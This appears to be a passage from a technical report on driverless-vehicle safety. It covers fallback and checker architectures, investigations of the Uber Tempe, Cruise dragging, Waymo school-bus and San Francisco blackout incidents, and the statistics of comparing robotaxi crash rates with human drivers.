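| Fleet operator | Keep cars off the road or restrict where they drive | Before each trip, and within minutes of a warning | Each car enforces its own operational design domain |

None of the defaults treats a lack of response as permission. The safety checker stays active while the assistant gives advice, so an outdated or mistaken approval cannot make the car drive into someone it has detected.

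Cars will use the defaults in normal operation. In the earlier queueing example, with 20 cars per assistant, about a quarter of requests would wait more than a minute. If cars stayed stopped across a junction while they waited, they would routinely block traffic. The operator would need more assistants or cars that can clear the junction by themselves.

People may also give the car conflicting instructions. For example, a passenger may press the stop button just as an assistant approves a manoeuvre around a parked van. A workable rule is that anyone can request a more cautious course, but only authorised staff can clear the car to resume. The stop button should make the car stop at the next suitable place, since an immediate stop could leave the passenger in the oncoming lane.

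### Three failures at once

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a two-lane road. Low sun blinds its front camera. Its side cameras can still see old paint from roadworks, which leads towards the oncoming lane at an angle of 3 degrees. At the same moment, the car loses its mobile connection.

A plausibility check compares the front camera with the lidar. The lidar still detects a car ahead that has vanished from the camera image, so the check marks the camera as unreliable after 0.2 seconds, during which the taxi travels 3 metres.

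The main planner now relies on the side cameras and starts to follow the old paint. The taxi has 0.8 metres to spare on each side of its lane, and at this angle it would cross the centre line after about one second. The safety checker can reject the planned path immediately, because the path covers the next three seconds and ends 2.4 metres to the left. The checker has to take the lane's position from the stored map and the kerb in the lidar data, since it would approve the path if it relied on the same paint.

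The backup channel takes over, using lidar, radar and the map. It cannot read traffic lights without a camera, so it must stop before the next junction. The taxi could brake at 4 m/s² and stop in its lane within 28 metres, but drivers behind it are facing the same sun and might not see it. Instead, it slows to 8 m/s and stops gently in a lay-by 120 metres ahead, which takes about 15.5 seconds in all. The backup, its power supply, and one set of brakes and steering have to work for that long.

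The car would normally notify an assistant of the planned stop. After one second without a connection, it applies the default and continues to the lay-by. A display shows the passengers what is happening and which door faces away from traffic. The operations centre notices that the taxi has stopped reporting and sends a crew to its last known position. The recorder keeps the rejected path, the camera's status and the time of the lost connection.

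In the same events, an architecture whose checker shares the planner's lane detection would drive the taxi into the oncoming lane. An architecture with three voting channels would have no majority if one channel had stopped sending output, another followed the painted markings and the third followed the map. The stored manoeuvre would then stop the taxi in its lane, in front of drivers who may not see it. If two channels followed the painted markings, they would outvote the correct one.

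The plan also depends on the map. If the lay-by closed last week and the lost connection kept the taxi from receiving the update, the backup needs to detect the barrier and choose another place to stop. All three failures will rarely happen together by chance, but an attacker could cause them with a bright light, some paint and a radio jammer. Testing the three defences one at a time would not show whether the backup can reach the lay-by without the camera and the connection.

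### When one learned model does most of the driving

A single network that turns sensor data into a path may not produce a list of detected objects to compare with the lidar, or a separate lane estimate to compare with the map. Taking a vote among three copies of the network would not help, because they would all make the same mistakes. The earlier classifier experiments suggest that even separately trained networks often err on the same inputs.

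Engineers can still check the path that the main network produces. But the checker has to perceive the road independently, so the car must keep a second perception system, which the main network was supposed to make unnecessary. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) also uses two perception systems. Several AI models vote in the main one, and the second uses simpler, non-AI algorithms and takes over when the models cannot be relied on.

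*SafetyNet* (2021) measured the benefit of a fallback layer for a learned planner. In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but passive driving, such as excessive caution, increased by 29.5%. The layer intervened mainly when the learned path left the drivable area, came too close to other road users, or required steering that the car could not perform. It checked for collisions with moving road users by predicting their movement, so it could not have protected anyone the perception system had missed.

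Human roles also become harder to define. A remote assistant can approve "cross the solid line and return" only if the system can output that plan and follow it. The attack experiments on models that reason in words showed that a model's explanation may not match its path. The assistant should therefore approve a path drawn on the map, and the checker should stop the car if the model departs from it.

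*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) applies similar ideas to robots and other machines that learned models control. It describes four layers:

- The model layer proposes actions and reports how uncertain they are.
- The system layer carries out permitted actions and contains failures.
- The evidence layer establishes which claims about the machine the tests and proofs support.
- The deployment layer keeps those claims valid through monitoring, human intervention and controlled updates.

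Most vehicle architectures cover only the model and system layers. The other two layers matter because parts that are each safe on their own may rest on incompatible assumptions. For example, engineers might verify a backup system for speeds up to 50 km/h, and a later update might let the planner drive at 70 km/h. Neither part is faulty, but the backup can no longer stop the vehicle in time. A deployment layer would block the update until engineers had tested the two parts together.

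The framework also proposes six levels, from T0, where trustworthiness is unsubstantiated, to T5, where a system remains trustworthy through controlled changes. A rating would apply to one machine, task and environment and, unlike an SAE level, would rest on a given body of evidence. Because the framework uses autonomous driving as its engineering model, its agreement with vehicle architectures is not independent support for them. According to the framework, stopping immediately can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load, as it can be for a car on a motorway.

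### The cost of extra parts

Every added part can also fail. At the failure rate Drago and colleagues assumed, a car with one complex part has a failure every 100,000 hours, while a car with three has one about every 33,000 hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars with three complex parts, each driven 10 hours a day, would have about one failure a day, and under Kopetz's design each failure ends a trip.

Leaving out duplicate components saves parts but complicates the software that switches between operating modes. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) describes a vehicle control system of this kind, with a normal mode and three fallback modes. The system chooses among them according to which computer or subsystem has failed. *Savvy* (2024) notes that deciding when to switch is difficult even with a single backup.

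If each part of a system can be working, silent or wrong, five parts have 3⁵, or 243, possible states, and ten have 59,049, not counting the order in which they fail. People easily overlook a case, so engineers use model checking, in which software explores every state of a simplified design. TTTech Auto reports that model checking showed Kopetz's architecture to be safe in every failure scenario. This result covers the logic for handling failed units. It does not show that a real checker will detect a pedestrian whom the planner has missed.

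Redundancy may not let developers relax the requirements for each channel. Under the car industry's standard for faults, developers can split a strict safety requirement between two channels only if each channel meets the original requirement by itself. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* concludes that each channel must keep its original level of integrity even when there are several.

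Safety and security measures can also interfere with each other. A brake controller that accepts only signed commands keeps intruders out, but if a key expires during a trip, it may reject a genuine command from the backup. The Autonomous plans to address this conflict in its next stage of work, along with how a developer can argue that two channels are independent enough.

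## What accident and incident investigations found

Several protections failed together in four real events, as they did in the invented example of the taxi that lost its front camera and mobile connection at the same moment. The real events were a death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018; a serious injury in San Francisco in 2023; a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025; and a driverless car passing a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. Investigators have documented the Tempe and 2023 San Francisco crashes in great detail. They have published only preliminary facts about the Austin event, and even less is on record about the power cut.

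### Tempe: five seconds of changing labels

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo SUV that Uber was testing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel, but Uber's automated driving system was in control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

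| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system took her for | What it expected or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | Saw no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Expected her to stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Expected her to stay still or to travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Expected her to stay still, then to travel along the next lane |
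| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle, fully in the car's lane | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Bicycle | The operator took hold of the steering |

The sensors first detected the pedestrian when the car was about 107 metres away, which left plenty of room to stop. But the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the label, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no known direction of travel. In the stop-sign experiments, by contrast, trackers protected the car by retaining objects when the detector missed them. Uber's software also made no allowance for people who cross away from crosswalks, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000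 times and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such people.

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The worry was reasonable, since in 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode, another vehicle had hit the Uber car from behind, though the NTSB does not say how many of these collisions followed needless braking. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. During the delay, the software checked the hazard again and the operator was supposed to take over, but no alert sounded until the second had passed. After that, the car was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this would prevent the collision entirely, not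 if it would just make the impact less severe.

Removing the delay alone would have achieved little. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when it recognised the emergency. Uber limited how fast braking could build up, so reaching full force took 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. If the car had started to brake at once within that limit, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the first instant, it would have hit her at about 18 mph. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had removed the delay, quadrupled the permitted rate of build-up and allowed the car to brake to make a crash less severe.

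The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking. Uber disabled this during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brake module could not prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk. In 17 of them, its system slowed the car enough for her to get clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked ideally. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scene on a closed course with a dummy, and the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

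The car in Tempe had a single-threat defence that might well have saved a life, but Uber lost the use of it when it combined two systems that each worked separately. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system should have priority in which circumstances.

The operator was the remaining safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. It names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

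It also blames Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. In the reviews it did carry out between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. The operator in the Tempe crash had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked her recordings.

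The operator chose to watch television at the wheel, whereas the drivers in the test-track experiments mistakenly trusted the car. But Uber already knew that its operators did such things, and it had designed the car to leave the hardest emergencies to them. Arizona did not correct this either, because it had no process for reviewing a company's safety plan before testing began.

### San Francisco: a safe stop that caused an injury

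On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two firms' timelines into one account.

The two reports are not neutral. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and GM. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light, so details that count against the company are more credible than its excuses.

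The unoccupied taxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light while a woman was crossing ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the taxi's lane first, in 2.6 seconds. In that time the taxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because it predicted that she would leave its lane before it reached her. The prediction was correct, but oncoming traffic then blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The taxi's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for collisions between other road users.

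The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, and from then on the taxi tracked her only intermittently. She entered its lane about 6.6 metres ahead, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Exponent calculated that braking immediately would have prevented that impact. The taxi sent its braking command half a second after she entered the lane and hit her at 18.6 mph.

The taxi stopped with the woman underneath. The software had misclassified the event as a side impact, and about a twentieth of a second later the taxi set off again to pull over and reach a minimal risk condition. It dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. It could have continued for up to 30 metres, but her body made a wheel spin, and the software treated the spinning as a fault and stopped the taxi. A side camera had her lower legs in view the whole time.

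Exponent found no hardware or software fault, so a second computer running the same software would probably have done the same thing. The pullover was a safeguard meant to keep stopped taxis from blocking traffic. The city had often complained about this, and Koopman thinks the complaints may have influenced the design.

Remote assistance could not have prevented the dragging, because even a perfectly attentive assistant cannot act in a twentieth of a second. Contractors in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds, but it was already moving by then. Koopman concludes that the contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, while Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw.

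Quicker braking could have prevented both injuries, but the car would have had to keep track of a person whom another car had just thrown sideways, and Cruise staff considered it unrealistic to plan for that. Another possible change is a rule requiring a car to stay where it is after hitting something until a person clears it to move. This rule would have prevented the dragging, though not the first impact, and it would have worked even though nobody had foreseen the accident. However, it would also block a lane for a few minutes after every minor bump.

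The people outside the car also coordinated poorly. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever did. Cruise's response team first rated the event as a minor collision. At 3:45 the next morning, a message in its crisis channel stated clearly that the taxi had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this by the time Cruise spoke to the authorities and the press, but the company disclosed different things to different audiences.

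| Date (2023) | Audience | What Cruise disclosed about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | Nothing, according to the department; Quinn Emanuel mentions internet problems during the meeting |
| 3 October | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety | Reportedly sent the full video, but did not discuss the dragging in the meeting and left it out of the written report |
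| 3 October | City transport, police and fire officials | Showed the full video and discussed it |
| 3 October | Journalists | Showed a video that ended at the moment of impact |
| 11 October | NHTSA | Left it out of a second written report |
| 13–16 October | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | Shared the full video |
| 2 November | NHTSA | Included it in a third written report |

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise notes that the order cited the company's failure to disclose the dragging at the first meeting. Uber had stopped its tests the day after the Tempe crash, but Cruise kept its fleet on the road for three more weeks, although another car could have misread a collision in the same way and moved off again. Regulators oversee the whole fleet, but during those weeks they were judging the danger while Cruise's written reports left out the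 most important fact, the dragging.

### Austin: the car asked and a person answered

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around its front, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month and described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

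Waymo explained the behaviour in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with NHTSA in December 2025. Its cars are designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature had not caused the problem until a software release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The feature and the new predictions together caused the violations, because a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and moved on.

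Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) that the update had made the cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses.

The Austin school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the district said that Waymo refused and had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December, two weeks after the update was complete.

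On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence, based on video evidence:

1. The bus had stopped on the opposite side of the road with red lights flashing and two stop arms extended.
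2. After the Waymo car stopped, three human drivers passed the bus.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another human driver passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the driver behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. The car had behaved better than the human drivers around it until the agent gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined why, and its preliminary account does not describe the images on the agent's screen. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report 12 to 24 months after the case opened.

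A wrong "no" sent the car past a place where children were boarding, which was far worse than the short wait a wrong "yes" would have caused an empty car. A more cautious design could require a second agent to confirm a "no", or keep the car still until the bus folds in its stop arms. A safety checker of the kind described earlier would probably not have helped, because it checks for collisions with road users it can detect or has reason to expect, while school bus laws exist to protect children who have not yet stepped into view. Waymo noted in its recall report that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. This is true, but it does not fully address the risk to children who are still hidden.

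Better recognition of flashing lights might have made the question unnecessary on 12 January, but it would not have prevented the violations Waymo described in the recall, because those cars had already recognised the bus and yielded to it. The recall remedy corrected the car's reasoning about blocking the bus, but the January car drove on for a different reason. The school district's proposal to keep the cars off the road during certain hours, which included the time of the January incident, was the bluntest measure anyone had suggested, and it would have covered both problems.

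The violations continued. The NTSB mentions another on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports one on 25 March. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. It stated that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

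Both statements can be true, but neither settles whether the update worked. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the remedy was complete, while the period afterwards lasted almost a year, or perhaps 35 weeks of school. If there were twice as many incidents after the remedy as before it, the weekly rate would still have fallen by about half. Having most incidents after the update therefore shows that the problem persisted, but not that the update was useless. Waymo's figure is also limited, because a car can break the law without receiving a citation and schools were closed for part of the time since March. To judge the update, NHTSA would need the number of violations per thousand stopped buses the cars met, before and after it.

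### The blackout: a shortage of answers

In December 2025, a fire caused a major power cut in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars sent requests for help faster than remote staff could answer them, and stood still at junctions while waiting. According to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), an aggregated news report, the stalled cars delayed one emergency vehicle by 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

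Waymo has disclosed that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty at any one time. That is about one agent for every 44 of the 3,067 vehicles in the December recall, though each agent covers fewer cars when some are parked or charging. In 2026, a Senate investigation raised concerns about how companies use remote operators, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet.

On an ordinary day, one agent for every 44 vehicles could be enough. In the earlier queueing example, where a single agent served 40 cars, callers waited four minutes on average. Waits are much shorter with a large shared team, because another agent can take the call when one is busy. If every car asked for help once every two hours and each request took two minutes, 70 agents would be handling about 51 requests at a time, and fewer than one request in 100 would have to wait.

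A power cut removes that advantage, since all the cars need help for the same reason at the same time. Suppose that 500 cars are driving in the dark area, that each reaches a dark junction after two minutes of driving, and that each asks for help every time. If a request takes two minutes, 70 agents can answer 35 a minute between them, even if they ignore every other city. Each car then gets an answer only about once every 14 minutes, and spends around 10 of those minutes waiting in the queue. These numbers are illustrative, but they allow a comparison of the possible remedies:

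| Remedy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|
| None | About 10 minutes |
| Twice as many agents | About 3 minutes |
| Cars ask at one dark junction in ten | Almost none |

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It said after the blackout that its cars were already programmed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm this. It said it would now give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. The calculation supports this choice, although people will now check fewer of the cars' decisions at junctions that also confuse human drivers.

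The rule about four-way stops defends against a single threat, and it could have worked well in a test with one car at one dark junction. The failure appeared only when hundreds of cars followed the same cautious procedure at once. A second mobile network would not have helped, because there were too few people. Operators therefore need to test the fleet and its staff together, for instance by simulating a district-wide power cut during the evening rush hour and counting the blocked junctions.

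### How often such things happen

Each of these cases became known because something had gone wrong, so they show how failures happen but not how often. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. The recall report lists 12 school-bus citations within about seven weeks, or about one per 1.2 million miles. But there was no stopped school bus on most of those miles, and the report does not give the number of stopped buses the cars met. A total of 12,000 would mean a citation at one in 1,000 stopped buses, while 1,200 would mean one in 100. Similarly, five human drivers passing one bus in Austin do not establish how often people do the same elsewhere.

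Accident investigations also leave out cases in which a human supervisor prevented the accident. They would not cover an Uber operator who looked up from a phone just in time, for example. The four cases in which human supervision failed or came too late therefore can't show how often it works. On the test track, most drivers did avoid the obstacle.

Investigations also make the drawbacks of adding a missing protection look smaller than they are. After the Tempe crash, it was obvious that the car should have braked as soon as it suspected a collision. A team deciding in advance would have had to weigh immediate braking against every false alarm on 50,000 earlier trips along the same road. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the braking delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, where needless braking is much less dangerous than at 45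 mph.

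## What crash rates and recalls show

A fleet's crash rate is its number of crashes divided by the miles it has driven. In the United States, companies must report crashes involving automated driving systems to the federal regulator, NHTSA, but they do not have to report mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so the best statistics available in late 2026 are about Waymo.

### Waymo's record

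By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. About 92 million of these were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
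|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury crash involving a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as bars on charts, so the intervals in the table are calculated from its published counts and percentages. The calculation uses the standard Poisson method for rare events and treats the human crash rate as exact.

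The improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and two single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, from 169 to 88, and these made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The most useful outside check comes from the insurer-funded IIHS. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. A Poisson method gives an interval of roughly 59% to 75% for that reduction, but doesn't allow for errors of judgement in reading the reports. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle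 91% less often than human drivers, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

Injuries were 81% lower in the IIHS study and 82% lower in Waymo's. Both studies rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage, so they are not fully independent. Still, the evidence is strong that these cars injure people much less often than average human drivers on the same city streets.

### Building a human benchmark

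A benchmark estimates how often human drivers would crash under similar conditions. Waymo builds its benchmark from police records and estimates of the miles people drive in each county. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways.

Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers are comparable only if both count crashes or both count crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the number of crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate with the 1.9 figure would make its relative crash rate look over 70% higher than it is.

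Police also never hear about many crashes involving human drivers, while a company has to report even an alleged injury. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the recorded human rate by about 47%. Without this correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so those comparisons probably favour the human drivers.

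The mix of roads matters even more. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo's reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%) mainly because the benchmarks differ. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

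The size of the reduction can also depend on which crashes are counted. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's reduction in San Francisco was only 35% for police-reportable crashes of all severities. In Austin, its rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample was small. These figures cover an earlier period and use a different benchmark, so they do not contradict Waymo's own, but they are a reason not to quote one percentage for every kind of crash.

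Injury counts also depend on how many people are in the car, and a driverless taxi on its way to a passenger is empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless vehicles in the federal crash reports were empty. Among the more severe crashes Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless vehicles and 66% of those involving human drivers. For occupied driverless vehicles the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes, which makes it unlikely that empty cars explain most of the reduction in injury crashes.

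Waymo counts every crash its moving cars are in, whoever caused it. This avoids disputes about blame, but it mixes the cars' errors with other people's. Insurance claims are closer to a measure of liability. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study covering 25.3 million miles by the insurer Swiss Re, which worked with Waymo. Waymo's property damage claims were 88% lower than the overall driving population's, and its bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, the paper gives reductions of 86% and 90%, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

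Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* examined 45 serious crashes and attributed most of them to human error. The crash that was most clearly Waymo's fault happened in Austin when a front wheel came off, which had nothing to do with the company's software. The passenger suffered a minor injury.

These comparisons are with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo has not calculated a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

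### Tesla and the other operators

Of the 159 police-reportable crashes in the IIHS study, 89 involved Waymo, 50 involved Cruise, 10 involved Amazon's Zoox and 10 involved other companies. Only Waymo's count can be converted to a crash rate, because the others did not publish their driverless mileage. Zoox's 10 crashes would be a good record if its cars had driven 10 million miles, but a poor one if they had driven 1 million.

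Public information on Tesla is even harder to use. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* mentions 58 incident reports behind an NHTSA investigation of Tesla's self-driving technology. NHTSA also opened an investigation of Tesla's Cybercab the day after it launched in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Neither fact gives a crash rate. Tesla accounts for most federal crash reports on Level 2 systems, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes more to its large fleet than to higher risk per mile. Even with mileage data, Tesla's Level 2 cars would not be comparable with Waymo's taxis, because a Level 2 crash rate measures the car and its supervising driver together.

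Raw crash counts mostly reflect how much each company drives. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles were in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California in 2026 up to 19 November. But Waymo runs by far the largest driverless service in the state. In Los Angeles, its crashes tripled in 2025 while its crash rate per mile fell.

Federal records can mislead researchers in other ways. Jang found that Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selected only "none" for 2021 to 2024 would get 455 incidents from Waymo and one from another company. Towing is a poor sign of severity, because operators tow cars that cannot resume driving by themselves, even after light damage. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle needed a tow, and in 159 the other vehicle did. A 2025 rule change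 also ended reporting of many minor scrapes, so total counts from before and after it are not comparable.

Jang avoided the mileage problem by studying what kinds of crashes each group has. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit another vehicle about one-eighth as often as another vehicle hit them. Human drivers, by definition, do both equally often. Excluding Waymo, the largest operator, the ratio was about one-seventh, but its confidence interval ran from zero to almost one-half. The other companies may share Waymo's low ratio, but it doesn't measure how often their cars crash.

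### How many miles are enough

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a fleet needs far more miles to produce a useful death rate. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated how many, starting from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose a fleet has the same death rate as human drivers, r = 1.09 per 100 million miles. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−rn). This probability falls to 5% at n = ln(20)/r, or about 275 million miles, so the fleet would be unlikely to drive that far without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

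Waymo's total in June 2026 was just short of 275 million miles. At 4 million miles a week, roughly the pace Waymo has reported, it would have driven about 360 million by early December. But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody has died, and the same method requires more miles after each death.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show the fleet is no worse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
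| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant one. It counts only three crashes that caused serious injury or death, though this excludes any for which Waymo could not obtain a police report. If none of the three was fatal, the upper limit on Waymo's death rate in June was 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate for human drivers. If each killed one person, the limit was 2.9. The mileage was therefore still too small to show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people, though the large drop in serious injuries makes this likely. The national rate is also only a rough benchmark for taxis on city streets.

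Showing that a fleet is slightly better than human drivers takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 55 deaths and the safer fleet about 44, a difference barely larger than chance could produce. A much larger improvement could be shown far sooner. A fleet with an 80% lower death rate than human drivers would average about one death in 435 million miles, and one death is the most it could have over that distance and still be shown to be safer.

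The calculation also assumes that the fleet does not change, but Waymo's total combines every software release since its driverless service began. At 4 million miles a week, a single release would need 69 weeks to reach 275 million miles. The release behind the school-bus recall was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, which is about 36 million miles at that rate. Even with no deaths, that distance would only rule out a death rate more than about eight times the human one.

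Discarding all earlier miles after every update is too strict, because most of the system usually stays the same. Counting them all in full assumes that the update made nothing worse, which can be checked against the types of crash that happen more often. If a release doubled Waymo's injury-crash rate, the expected number of injury crashes in those nine weeks would be 48 instead of 24, and the company's analysts would probably notice. Someone who looked only at the cumulative figure might not, because the reduction since the start of the service would fall only from 82% to 80%.

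### Flooded roads and closed lanes

An average can also hide a condition that the cars handle badly but rarely encounter. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs past a closed work zone, and a fleet has 100 serious-injury crashes per million of those miles, nearly 500 times the human average for all roads. Those crashes would add only 0.01 to the overall rate per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in serious crashes would still be about 90%.

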